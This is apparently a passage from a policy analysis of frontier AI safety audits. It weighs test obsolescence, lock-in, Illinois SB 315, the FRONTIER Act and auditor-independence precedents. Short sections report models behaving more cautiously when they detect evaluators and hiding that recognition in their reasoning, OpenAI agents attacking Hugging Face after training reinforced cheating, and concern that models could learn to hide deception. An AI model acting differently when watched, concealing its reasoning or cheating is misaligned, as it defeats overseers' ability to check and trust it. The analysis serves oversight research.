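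This explains why Anthropic became more worried, but tests go out of date just as quickly when the danger is clearer. Anthropic's June framework addresses that problem by asking for an evaluator's own view of the developer's risk report and leaving the choice of test open, which is compatible with opposing rigid standards. Anthropic also acknowledges in the framework that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

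Amodei's essay is harder to reconcile with the 2025 position. It calls for blocking models that do not meet "high standards of safety". Someone would have to write those standards, and Anthropic's earlier warning would apply to them.

### How a standard becomes locked in

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the economic theory of lock-in famous. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept a design from the 1870s in use after August Dvorak patented a better one in 1936.

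W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a general model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Some buyers prefer A and others B. Suppose a buyer prefers B by 3 points, and each earlier adopter adds half a point to a technology's value. The buyer will still choose A once it is more than six adopters ahead, because that lead is worth more than 3 points. After that everyone chooses A, so a chance run of early buyers who prefer A can decide the outcome.

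Safety tests can also gain value from adoption, since a score means more when competitors have taken the same test. Suppose six developers all use an old test, which is worth 4 to each of them plus 1 for every other developer that uses it, for a total of 9 each. A new test is worth 7 plus 1 for every other user. A developer that switched alone would get only 7, although each would get 12 if all six switched together.

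| Situation | Value to one developer |
|---|---|
| All six use the old test | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| It switches to the new test alone | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| All six switch | 7 + 5 = 12 |

Each developer would gain 3 if they all switched, but one that switched alone would lose 2. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) shows that companies will switch if they know they all prefer the new standard, because the first to move can count on the others to follow. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, they may keep the old standard even when they all prefer the new one. Suppose the first developer thinks that either all five others will follow or none will. It should switch only if it puts the chance of being followed above 40%.

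If a statute names the old test, developers that adopt the new one still have to pay for the old one, so fewer will make the change. But a regulator with the power to choose the test could move all six developers to the new one at once.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in does much damage. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard unconvincing. Some of it came from a wartime Navy study in which Dvorak was probably involved, and a later government study found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that keeping an old standard is a mistake only if a better one is worth the cost of switching. In the example, if changing tests cost each developer 4, all six would do better to keep the old test, because switching would gain them only 3.

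That defense works less well for safety tests than for keyboards. Offices that keep a slow keyboard bear most of the loss themselves, but many of the people harmed by a danger that a test misses would have no say in which test developers use. If the new test were worth another 10 to the public, switching would leave society 4 better off, even though the developers would lose 6 in total.

### The light-water reactor

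Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) describes an early choice of technology that persisted for decades. In the 1950s, engineers could choose between several kinds of reactor, which used different materials to cool the core and slow down neutrons. The U.S. Navy developed submarine reactors that used ordinary water, known as light water, so American manufacturers already had years of experience with it when electricity companies began buying reactors. Britain and France had backed gas-cooled reactors and Canada had chosen heavy water, but light water came to dominate the world market, and France eventually adopted it too. Cowan concluded that light water dominated largely because of its head start, although experts considered it inferior to other designs.

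Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts apply here too. No other reactor design received as much money and practice as light water, so nobody knows how good the others would have become. The case is better evidence that a choice made for one purpose can become the default for another. The compact light-water reactor suited submarines, and it then became the default for power stations, whether or not it was the best choice for them.

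American regulators then wrote rules around the winning design. The general design criteria they issued in 1971 were written for water-cooled plants and fit other kinds of reactor poorly. In 2019 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to create, by the end of 2027, a licensing framework open to every kind of reactor.

A power reactor costs billions of dollars and runs for decades, while an AI test is mostly questions and software and is far cheaper to replace. AI testing therefore has nothing that matches the physical lock-in of nuclear power. Legal lock-in could be similar, because amending a statute takes a legislature the same effort whether the statute describes a reactor or an AI test.

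### How quickly AI tests age

SWE-bench Verified has a model fix 500 real problems in published software and then checks whether each repair works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, after it had become a standard measure of programming skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) said the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had encountered its problems or answers in their training data. A high score might therefore reflect memory instead of skill.

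Many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were also faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct repairs. Even a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers might therefore score no more than about 84%. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

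A law written in August 2024 could have required extra security checks for any model scoring above 85%. A model that had not memorized the answers might never have reached that score, however skilled it was, so companies could have complied fully without ever triggering the checks.

SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred test for eighteen months. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its audit requirement starts almost exactly eighteen months later, in January 2028. A test named in the law could be obsolete by the first audit.

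But the story also weakens part of the lock-in argument. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified and the whole industry had adopted it, yet OpenAI dropped it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Developers seem able to abandon a voluntary test quickly, though a legally required one would have been much harder to leave.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said it couldn't reliably measure above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that limit. If a law had applied its strictest duties only to models that could handle 40-hour tasks, nobody could have reliably determined which models it covered.

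Models may also behave differently when tested. In August, researchers at Transluce, an independent AI lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models no longer revealed in their visible reasoning that they had recognized the person. A new test could have the same weakness as the one it replaced.

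Other parts of an audit go out of date much more slowly. An auditor can ask who had access to the model weights, whether the company reported an incident within 72 hours and whether staff ran the tests they had promised. These questions will still make sense when models are far more capable. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic, detailed reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, and continuous monitoring of systems that change often.

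### A safety test with a pass mark

China already has the kind of fixed standard that the objection warns about. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a standard for AI services that requires a developer to maintain at least 500 test questions its model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. When tested on samples from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, say the standard gives companies clear guidance, but its effects on the quality and cost of AI systems are unknown.

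A developer could meet such a standard by training its model on similar questions, without making it much safer when people ask in unexpected ways. The pass mark also allows one failure in twenty, so if failures were random, someone who asked 20 forbidden questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That may be acceptable for some prohibited content, but it would be alarming for instructions on making a biological weapon.

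### Auditing without a fixed test

The Illinois law doesn't name a test, so a developer can replace an obsolete one, such as SWE-bench Verified, in its annual framework update without waiting for the legislature. The audit may still be too weak for other reasons.

A poor standard could still become established more gradually. In a new field, the "best practices" that Illinois auditors must follow may be whatever the first auditors do. With only about a dozen audits a year, one or two firms could determine how all of them are done. Developers might also keep a useless test because dropping it would look like a retreat from safety. The wasted effort Amodei described arose under a voluntary plan that Anthropic was free to change. A company might hesitate even more to change a plan that an auditor was checking.

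Auditors could counter this by judging the tests as well as checking that staff ran them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, not only confirm results on tests the company chose. In Illinois, an auditor could recommend replacing a test that no longer works.

A standard that avoids technical detail altogether can last for years, but only because it doesn't specify how safe a system has to be. Hadfield and Clark point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to write an AI policy, assess its systems' effects and keep records, but leaves the business to work out how to measure and reduce the risks.

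### Standards that expire

Legislators could let an agency choose the tests and give each one an expiry date. Suppose every test stays useful for 18 months, as SWE-bench Verified did, and officials need two years to write a replacement. If they start only when the old test fails, the official standard will be obsolete for 24 of every 42 months, or 57% of the time. If an expiry date makes them start as soon as they adopt each test, the standard will be obsolete for 6 of every 24 months, or 25% of the time. If they could write a replacement in six months, they could avoid any gap by starting early enough.

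The law would also have to specify what happens when a test expires before its replacement is ready. Keeping the old test would defeat the purpose of the expiry date, but dropping it could leave developers with no test to pass.

Two years may be optimistic. Khan, in her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, noted that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that, four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. OpenAI's proposal to have CAISI, the federal testing center, develop evaluation methods with developers might be faster. But Khan warned that an agency that keeps revising its standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable companies. She wanted the public to be able to comment and officials to give reasons for each change. Those safeguards would make influence easier to see, but they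 would also slow revision, and the tests go out of date quickly.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, if an auditor found that a model's safeguards block help with biological weapons, and the developer then replaced those safeguards, it could no longer rely on the finding. This would stop a company from using an old audit to vouch for a system that had since changed, although someone would still have to notice the change and check again.

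### Competing verifiers

Hadfield and Clark want to replace slow official revision with competition. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set the goals and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the goals would win clients, and one that failed to meet them could lose its license.

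They apply the idea to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which each frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose methods gave high confidence that terrorists couldn't get meaningful help from the model. The experts would keep re-evaluating the license holders and could require more of them as attacks and defenses improved, so the law wouldn't have to specify a particular test.

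The proposal works best where the government can observe results. Hadfield and Clark suggest judging the regulators of self-driving cars partly by accident rates, but catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar measure. If a lax regulator's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the regulator would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would take much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

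The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies couldn't support a competitive market of regulators, and that competition would also fail if switching were too expensive. They suggest limits on market share, rules to make switching easier and a global market with more customers. They also warn that governments may neglect oversight, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the U.S. aviation regulator's supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

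The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers borrows from this approach, and the verifiers could change their methods without asking Congress. But only the very largest developers would be required to hire them, so the market might be too small for competition to improve those methods. The bill's flexibility would then depend on how often the Commerce Department revised its licensing rules.

### Learning from early audits

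Delaying audits has a drawback too, because auditors learn by auditing. OpenAI found SWE-bench Verified's faults only after developers had used it for more than a year. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Auditors who work with several developers can also compare the developers' practices and spread the better ones. A feasibility study like the one NetChoice proposed could count the existing auditors and describe their methods, but it couldn't show how those methods work in a real audit.

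Without a mandate, few auditors may invest in better methods, and opponents could keep arguing that the field is too immature for a mandate. Amodei mentioned the related Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

But learning can also contribute to lock-in. In Arthur's model, technologies improve with use, so an early leader can pull further ahead of an alternative with more potential. Light water reactors benefited in this way. If every auditor began with the same method, they might become very good at it and never discover a better one. Letting auditors try different methods would reduce that risk but make their results harder to compare.

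### Financial audits before auditing standards

American financial auditing began without the standards that NetChoice wants in place first. After the 1929 stock market crash, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their financial statements. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allowed a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to require audited annual reports from listed companies. Accountants had some published guidance on procedures, but their profession hadn't yet adopted formal auditing standards.

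In December 1938, a fraud came to light at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company. About $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets didn't exist. The auditors had examined the company's inventory records but had never gone to see whether the inventory was there, and accepted practice at the time didn't require them to.

In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants told auditors to observe inventory counts and confirm debts directly with customers. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase Illinois also uses. The profession formally adopted a set of such standards in 1948, fifteen years after Congress first required audits.

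Early audits with poor methods didn't prevent better ones. Congress required audits but didn't specify the procedures, so the profession could change them within months of the scandal. If the 1933 act had listed the steps of an audit without including a warehouse visit, accountants might have had to wait for Congress to amend it before requiring one.

This precedent is less reassuring for AI because auditors corrected their methods only after a large fraud. McKesson survived the fraud, but a disaster would be an unacceptable way to discover a gap in a biological weapons test. Financial auditors also had longer to catch up, because counting stock is as useful now as it was in 1939, while some AI tests become obsolete in less than two years.

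Companies paid their own auditors in the 1930s, and they still do, despite repeated scandals over conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues say the profession has continued to struggle with such conflicts even after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002. Auditors could add a warehouse visit without threatening anyone's business, but changing who paid them would have upset both the accounting firms and their clients.

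### Which audit designs the objection defeats

How much damage an obsolete test can do depends on who has the power to replace it.

| Design | What the law fixes | Who can replace an outdated test |
|---|---|---|
| A named test and pass mark in a statute | The test and the score | The legislature |
| Tests chosen by an agency, as in OpenAI's plan for CAISI | The agency's role | The agency |
| Licensed verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act | The duty to be judged adequate | The verifier, within the licensing rules |
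| Review of a developer's risk report, as in Anthropic's framework | The questions the evaluator must answer | The developer or the evaluator |
| Compliance audit of a developer's own framework, as in Illinois | The duty to write a framework and follow it | The developer |

The objection defeats the first design, at least for tests of what a model can do. The best-known programming test lasted eighteen months, and few legislatures could update a law that quickly. The objection is also serious for tests chosen by an agency, which would need enough staff, short deadlines and protection from industry influence. It is much weaker against the other three designs and gives little reason to delay the Illinois audits. The leading American proposals don't put a named safety test or pass mark into a statute, so opponents who use this argument against them are mostly criticizing something the proposals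 don't contain.

Those proposals do contain one technical standard that could age badly, the computing threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for reporting models at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the same number appears in SB 1047, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Legislators had good reason to copy it, because matching definitions make compliance easier. Lock-in begins the same way in the economists' models, with each new adopter gaining by choosing what earlier ones chose.

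In its June framework, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in the laws, and noted that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If developers learned to build such a model with half the computing power that the laws specify, the laws would not cover it, however rich the company that trained it. Anthropic suggested that legislators might eventually define covered models by what they can do. That would bring back the problem of measuring capabilities, so having an agency review the threshold every year may work better.

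Federal preemption could make mistakes harder to correct. When states can write their own audit rules, one can try a different method and others can copy it if it works. If Congress barred states from writing their own rules, as Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would, the whole country would depend on federal officials to notice a failed standard.

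## Whether the audits developers accept would constrain them

A developer gives up little by supporting an audit that can't find problems or make anyone fix them, so observers learn little about its motives from that support. Suppose they think a developer is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to want only good publicity. Both kinds of developer would support a weak audit, so support leaves the probability that the developer is sincere at 50%. If the audit were strict, and 90% of sincere developers but only 30% of the others would support it, support would raise that probability to 75%, or 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3).

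OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit. How much their endorsement reveals depends on what an auditor could find and what would happen after a finding.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires every large developer to hire an auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. No state office has to approve the choice, and the same auditor can stay indefinitely. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the following year.

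That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. At the $5 million annual fee assumed earlier, an auditor that hopes to keep a client for five more years has $25 million at stake. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, the auditor would lose an expected $10 million in future fees, even though its fee for the current year was safe.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and the truth of the developer's safety statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor has to examine them only where the developer's framework makes promises about them.

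Section 10 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including using outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum for outside assessment, which allows vague promises like the one the NYU Stern Center quoted.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. This may be the most demanding part of the audit, because the auditor has to judge how the company works. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep anyone safe. An auditor could add a warning that it wouldn't, but the recommendations the act requires are about improving compliance.

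An auditor could complete the audit that Illinois's frontier AI law requires without testing a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* is therefore generous in describing the law as the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law guarantees auditors access to necessary materials but doesn't mention staff interviews or use of the company's systems. If a developer refused an auditor's request, the attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to have the required audit, but resolving the dispute might take a lawsuit.

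The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which must publish a redacted version and its own summary within 30 days. State officials also see only a redacted version, and the act has no procedure for challenging a redaction. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. But the report must explain the auditor's methods and what it reviewed, so readers should be able to recognize a superficial audit.

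A developer faces no penalty for a bad finding in itself, and has no duty to respond to it or follow the auditor's advice. But the developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and the auditor's report could help the attorney general prove that it did.

If the auditor found that staff had asked only thirty of the fifty questions about pathogens promised in the framework described earlier, the developer could start asking all fifty, or it could rewrite the framework to promise thirty and publish a justification within 30 days. Either would give it a clean audit the next year. The Illinois audit could still expose a company that published an ambitious plan and ignored it, which outsiders now have little means of discovering.

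### What the federal verifiers could do

The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, though the bill would also give auditors access to staff and systems. The reviews by licensed verifiers would go much further. The table compares these reviews with the Illinois audit, using the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | Illinois audit | Federal verifier's assessment |
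|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer, from organizations with a federal license |
| Main question | Did the developer follow Section 10 and its own framework? | Are the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations adequate? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems |
| What officials see | A redacted report | The full report, when the developer gets it |
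| Second check | None | The Commerce Department can order a new assessment to test the findings |
| After a bad finding | No duty to respond | A written response, then the verifier's opinion of it |

A verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. If it later learned that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so in a new report.

The bill tries to give verifiers incentives beyond their fees. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified lacked adequate protection. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them. They would have less to fear from the courts, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes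 except in cases of willful misconduct.

Even this review might not force a developer to change anything. The bill would fine the largest developers for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for rejecting a recommendation. A developer could respond that it disagreed, and the department would then receive the verifier's opinion that the response was inadequate. The bill requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it's unclear whether those rules would apply to developers or to verifiers. Otherwise, the department's main power to intervene is the suspension order, which requires an imminent danger.

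OpenAI's support for the verification clause is still better evidence of conviction than its support for SB 315, because a verifier could tell the government that OpenAI's safety plan was inadequate even if the company had followed it fully.

### How much confidence an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence readers can have in the conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

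| Level | Access and evidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company; conclusions mostly about a particular system | Matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, with evidence from the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
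| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include access to a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies and the law.

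The Illinois audit doesn't match any single level on this scale. It covers the organization as a whole, as an AAL-2 audit would, but an auditor could satisfy the statute by relying largely on the company's own documents. If staff had kept a damaging test result out of the files, the auditor might never learn of it. The federal assessment is closer to AAL-2 because the verifier could question staff and examine systems, and would have to judge whether the protections were good enough. Neither law would require anything like AAL-4, an audit nobody can yet carry out.

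### Gujarat's pollution audits

The Indian state of Gujarat has required some factories to hire outside pollution auditors since 1996. As in Illinois, the companies chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state's regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterward, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

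Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke), but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

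This is the strongest evidence that an auditor's independence affects the company's behavior as well as the audit report. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. The regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, which gave companies a reason to care about an honest report. An Illinois developer would face a comparatively small fine.

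AI audits are also harder to repeat than emissions tests. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare the numbers, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority. Many of the promises in a framework are easier to check, such as whether staff ran a test before a model's release.

The Illinois audit has none of the three main features of the Gujarat reform. The federal bill comes close to one, since the department could order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings. Random assignment wouldn't be hard to administer for only about a dozen large developers. A state office could collect the fees and choose at random from a list of qualified auditors.

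Brundage has suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. He and his colleagues also proposed waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and a nonprofit that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The United States set up a similar body for financial auditors in 2002.

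### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year and publish the results.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or 4.6%, and the notices the law requires for job applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.

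This freedom may also have made the published results look better. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. Ratios below that are commonly treated as a warning sign in American discrimination cases, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. The software might have been fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the software or decided that the law didn't cover it.

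In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because job applicants seldom know that software has screened them. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about such issues, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

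Frontier developers would find it harder to escape notice in this way. Illinois uses computing power and revenue to define which developers are covered, and it will publish a list of those that register. Anyone could check the websites of the dozen or so companies on it. Developers' main discretion in Illinois is over what their frameworks promise and what they redact, so the likelier problem is a published audit with little in it.

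The comptroller's findings are more worrying for enforcement. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer skips an audit or violates its framework. A redacted audit will help little if nobody in that office has the time or expertise to follow up on it.

### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. These audits resemble the Illinois one more than the Gujarat or New York ones because they examine how a technology company manages risk, often without an agreed number to measure.

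The act uses broad terms. For example, a platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor draws on them when setting the audit's criteria. If one platform defined timely as two days and another as ten, both could pass. An auditor can object to a benchmark, but starts from the platform's own definition.

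Before the first reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditing firms might reduce an ambitious law to familiar procedures. In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Solarova and colleagues examined some of the reports, focusing on the rules about recommendation systems, advertising based on sensitive data, and the profiling of children. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods and rarely examined the algorithms in technical depth.

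These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned stricter benchmarks to some platforms or measured the harm to users. But they suggest that a company's influence over the standard can matter even when the auditor is honest. Illinois gives developers more of this influence than Europe does, since the developer's own framework supplies most of what the auditor checks.

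The European rules are stricter in other ways. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Unlike Illinois's rules, they also require the platform to explain, within a month after any report that isn't entirely positive, what it will do about each recommendation or why it won't follow it.

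The Commission can act without waiting for an audit. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. An audit law puts more pressure on a company when the regulator can also investigate on its own.

### What outsiders can examine today

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors check the developer's own work, perhaps by repeating a test or reviewing whether it measures the right thing. Others apply their own methods, such as trying to break the model's safeguards. Developers also hire specialists, such as biologists, to help design internal tests. Their help may make a model safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent check.

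These are technical assessments, and the Forum's account excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing, but it still shows what an auditor who reads only documents could miss. Documents explain how safeguards are supposed to work, not necessarily how they perform under attack. The Forum notes that training a model to refuse dangerous requests often changes it only superficially, so a determined user can still use the harmful capabilities.

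The Forum wants assessors to have "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues call for "deep, secure access". The positions could be compatible if everyone agreed on what was necessary. At present the developer usually decides what is necessary, because it can set the terms of a voluntary assessment or refuse one.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to reduce that conflict. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that an outside test normally requires one side to trust the other. If evaluators send their questions to the company, it might use them to prepare future models, but if the company hands over its model weights, someone might steal them. The pilot put the questions and the weights inside a secure part of a computer, where neither side could see what the other had supplied.

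According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage leads, ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran in the secure area, so that it couldn't secretly send the questions or weights elsewhere.

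The method addresses part of the trade-secret objection to technical assessments. MINT Research puts the extra computation at less than 5%, though legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The 2026 pilot was a substantial advance on a 2024 demonstration that used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five sample questions.

The evaluation's limits are also clear from MINT Research's account. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, inexpensive model that had been generally available for more than a year and was small enough to run on one chip. Some of Google's code was too complicated to convert into a form the evaluators could inspect. Google's own services helped verify that the secure area was working as promised. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

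AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier developers, although it accepts free use of some companies' models. That makes it more independent than an auditor that depends on clients' fees. But Google agreed to the pilot voluntarily and had no obligation to act on the result. The pilot shows that a developer can allow secure outside testing, but it can't show what Google would accept if the model were its newest and the findings were public.

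The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more revealing, because there was a serious failure to explain. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed much of what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreed scope left out how the behavior had arisen during training. MINT Research notes that OpenAI published its own analysis of that question on the same day and that OpenAI acknowledged training had reinforced some of the cheating. The public therefore had only the company's account of an important possible cause.

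Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had asked for this kind of access in July. It wants outsiders to examine versions of a model from partway through training, the data used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs. A model could learn to deceive its developer early in training and later learn to hide it, so a test of the finished version might find nothing. Apollo also doubts that developers will buy such reviews for their own benefit, because they have the least reason to investigate the problems that most need an outsider.

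### A modest audit as a first step

Supporters can reply that accepting a limited audit is the only realistic way to get a better one. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and call for research and trials to make the two highest levels possible. AVERI endorsed SB 315 even though its own proposals go much further. The NYU Stern Center argued that the requirement would also encourage more firms to develop auditing expertise.

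The Illinois law also requires the state's emergency management agency to send the legislature and governor a report with any recommended changes to the act by January 1, 2029, and every year after that. The first report is due a year after the audit requirement begins, so some completed audits may be available by then. Developers will also have had to put specific executives in charge of safety controls and keep records that a stricter auditor could later use.

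This reply is convincing about skills and records, but Gujarat shows why experience may not be enough. Its auditors had been auditing for more than a decade when the experiment began, and they were still reporting the numbers factories wanted. They reported more honestly after the researchers changed who chose and paid them and who checked their work. The state adopted random assignment in 2015, nineteen years after the audits began.

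A weak audit could also create opposition to a stronger one. Auditing firms that depend on developers' fees would have a reason to resist random assignment, and a developer could point to a series of clean reports as proof that it needed no closer scrutiny.

Illinois could improve its audits without waiting for better tests of AI models by assigning the auditors, reading their reports unredacted and requiring developers to answer each finding. A developer that already follows its framework would lose little from these changes, but one that doesn't could lose a lot. A developer's position on the changes would therefore reveal more about its motives than its support for the original bill does.

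## How regulated firms in other industries shaped later rules

Frontier AI laws are too recent to show how often early rules shape later ones, so the best evidence comes from industries with a longer record. Banks, retailers, employers and cigarette makers have influenced the rules that govern them, sometimes years before officials settled the details. Their influence lasted for decades in some cases but disappeared within months of a scandal in others.

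### How an early commitment can lower a standard

A company can influence a future rule by building its products to a standard it finds comfortable before anyone drafts the rule. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market in which two companies sell products of different quality and a regulator plans to set a minimum quality.

When two companies sell products of different quality, a minimum standard normally benefits society but lowers the industry's profits, because the weaker company has to improve, the products become more alike, and the companies compete harder on price. The better company therefore has a reason to want a low minimum even if it could meet a higher one. Lutz and colleagues found that if the better company can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a lower standard and society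 ends up worse off.

This simplified example uses illustrative numbers, leaves out prices and shows only the regulator's choice. A standard of 6 brings society benefits of 20 at a cost of 8, while a standard of 10 brings benefits of 26 at a cost of 12. If the leading company has already built to 6, moving to 10 means replacing much of what it built, at a cost of 10.

| | Net benefit of a standard of 6 | Net benefit of a standard of 10 |
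|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built anything yet | 20 − 8 = 12 | 26 − 12 = 14 |
| The leader has already built to 6 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 26 − 10 = 16 |

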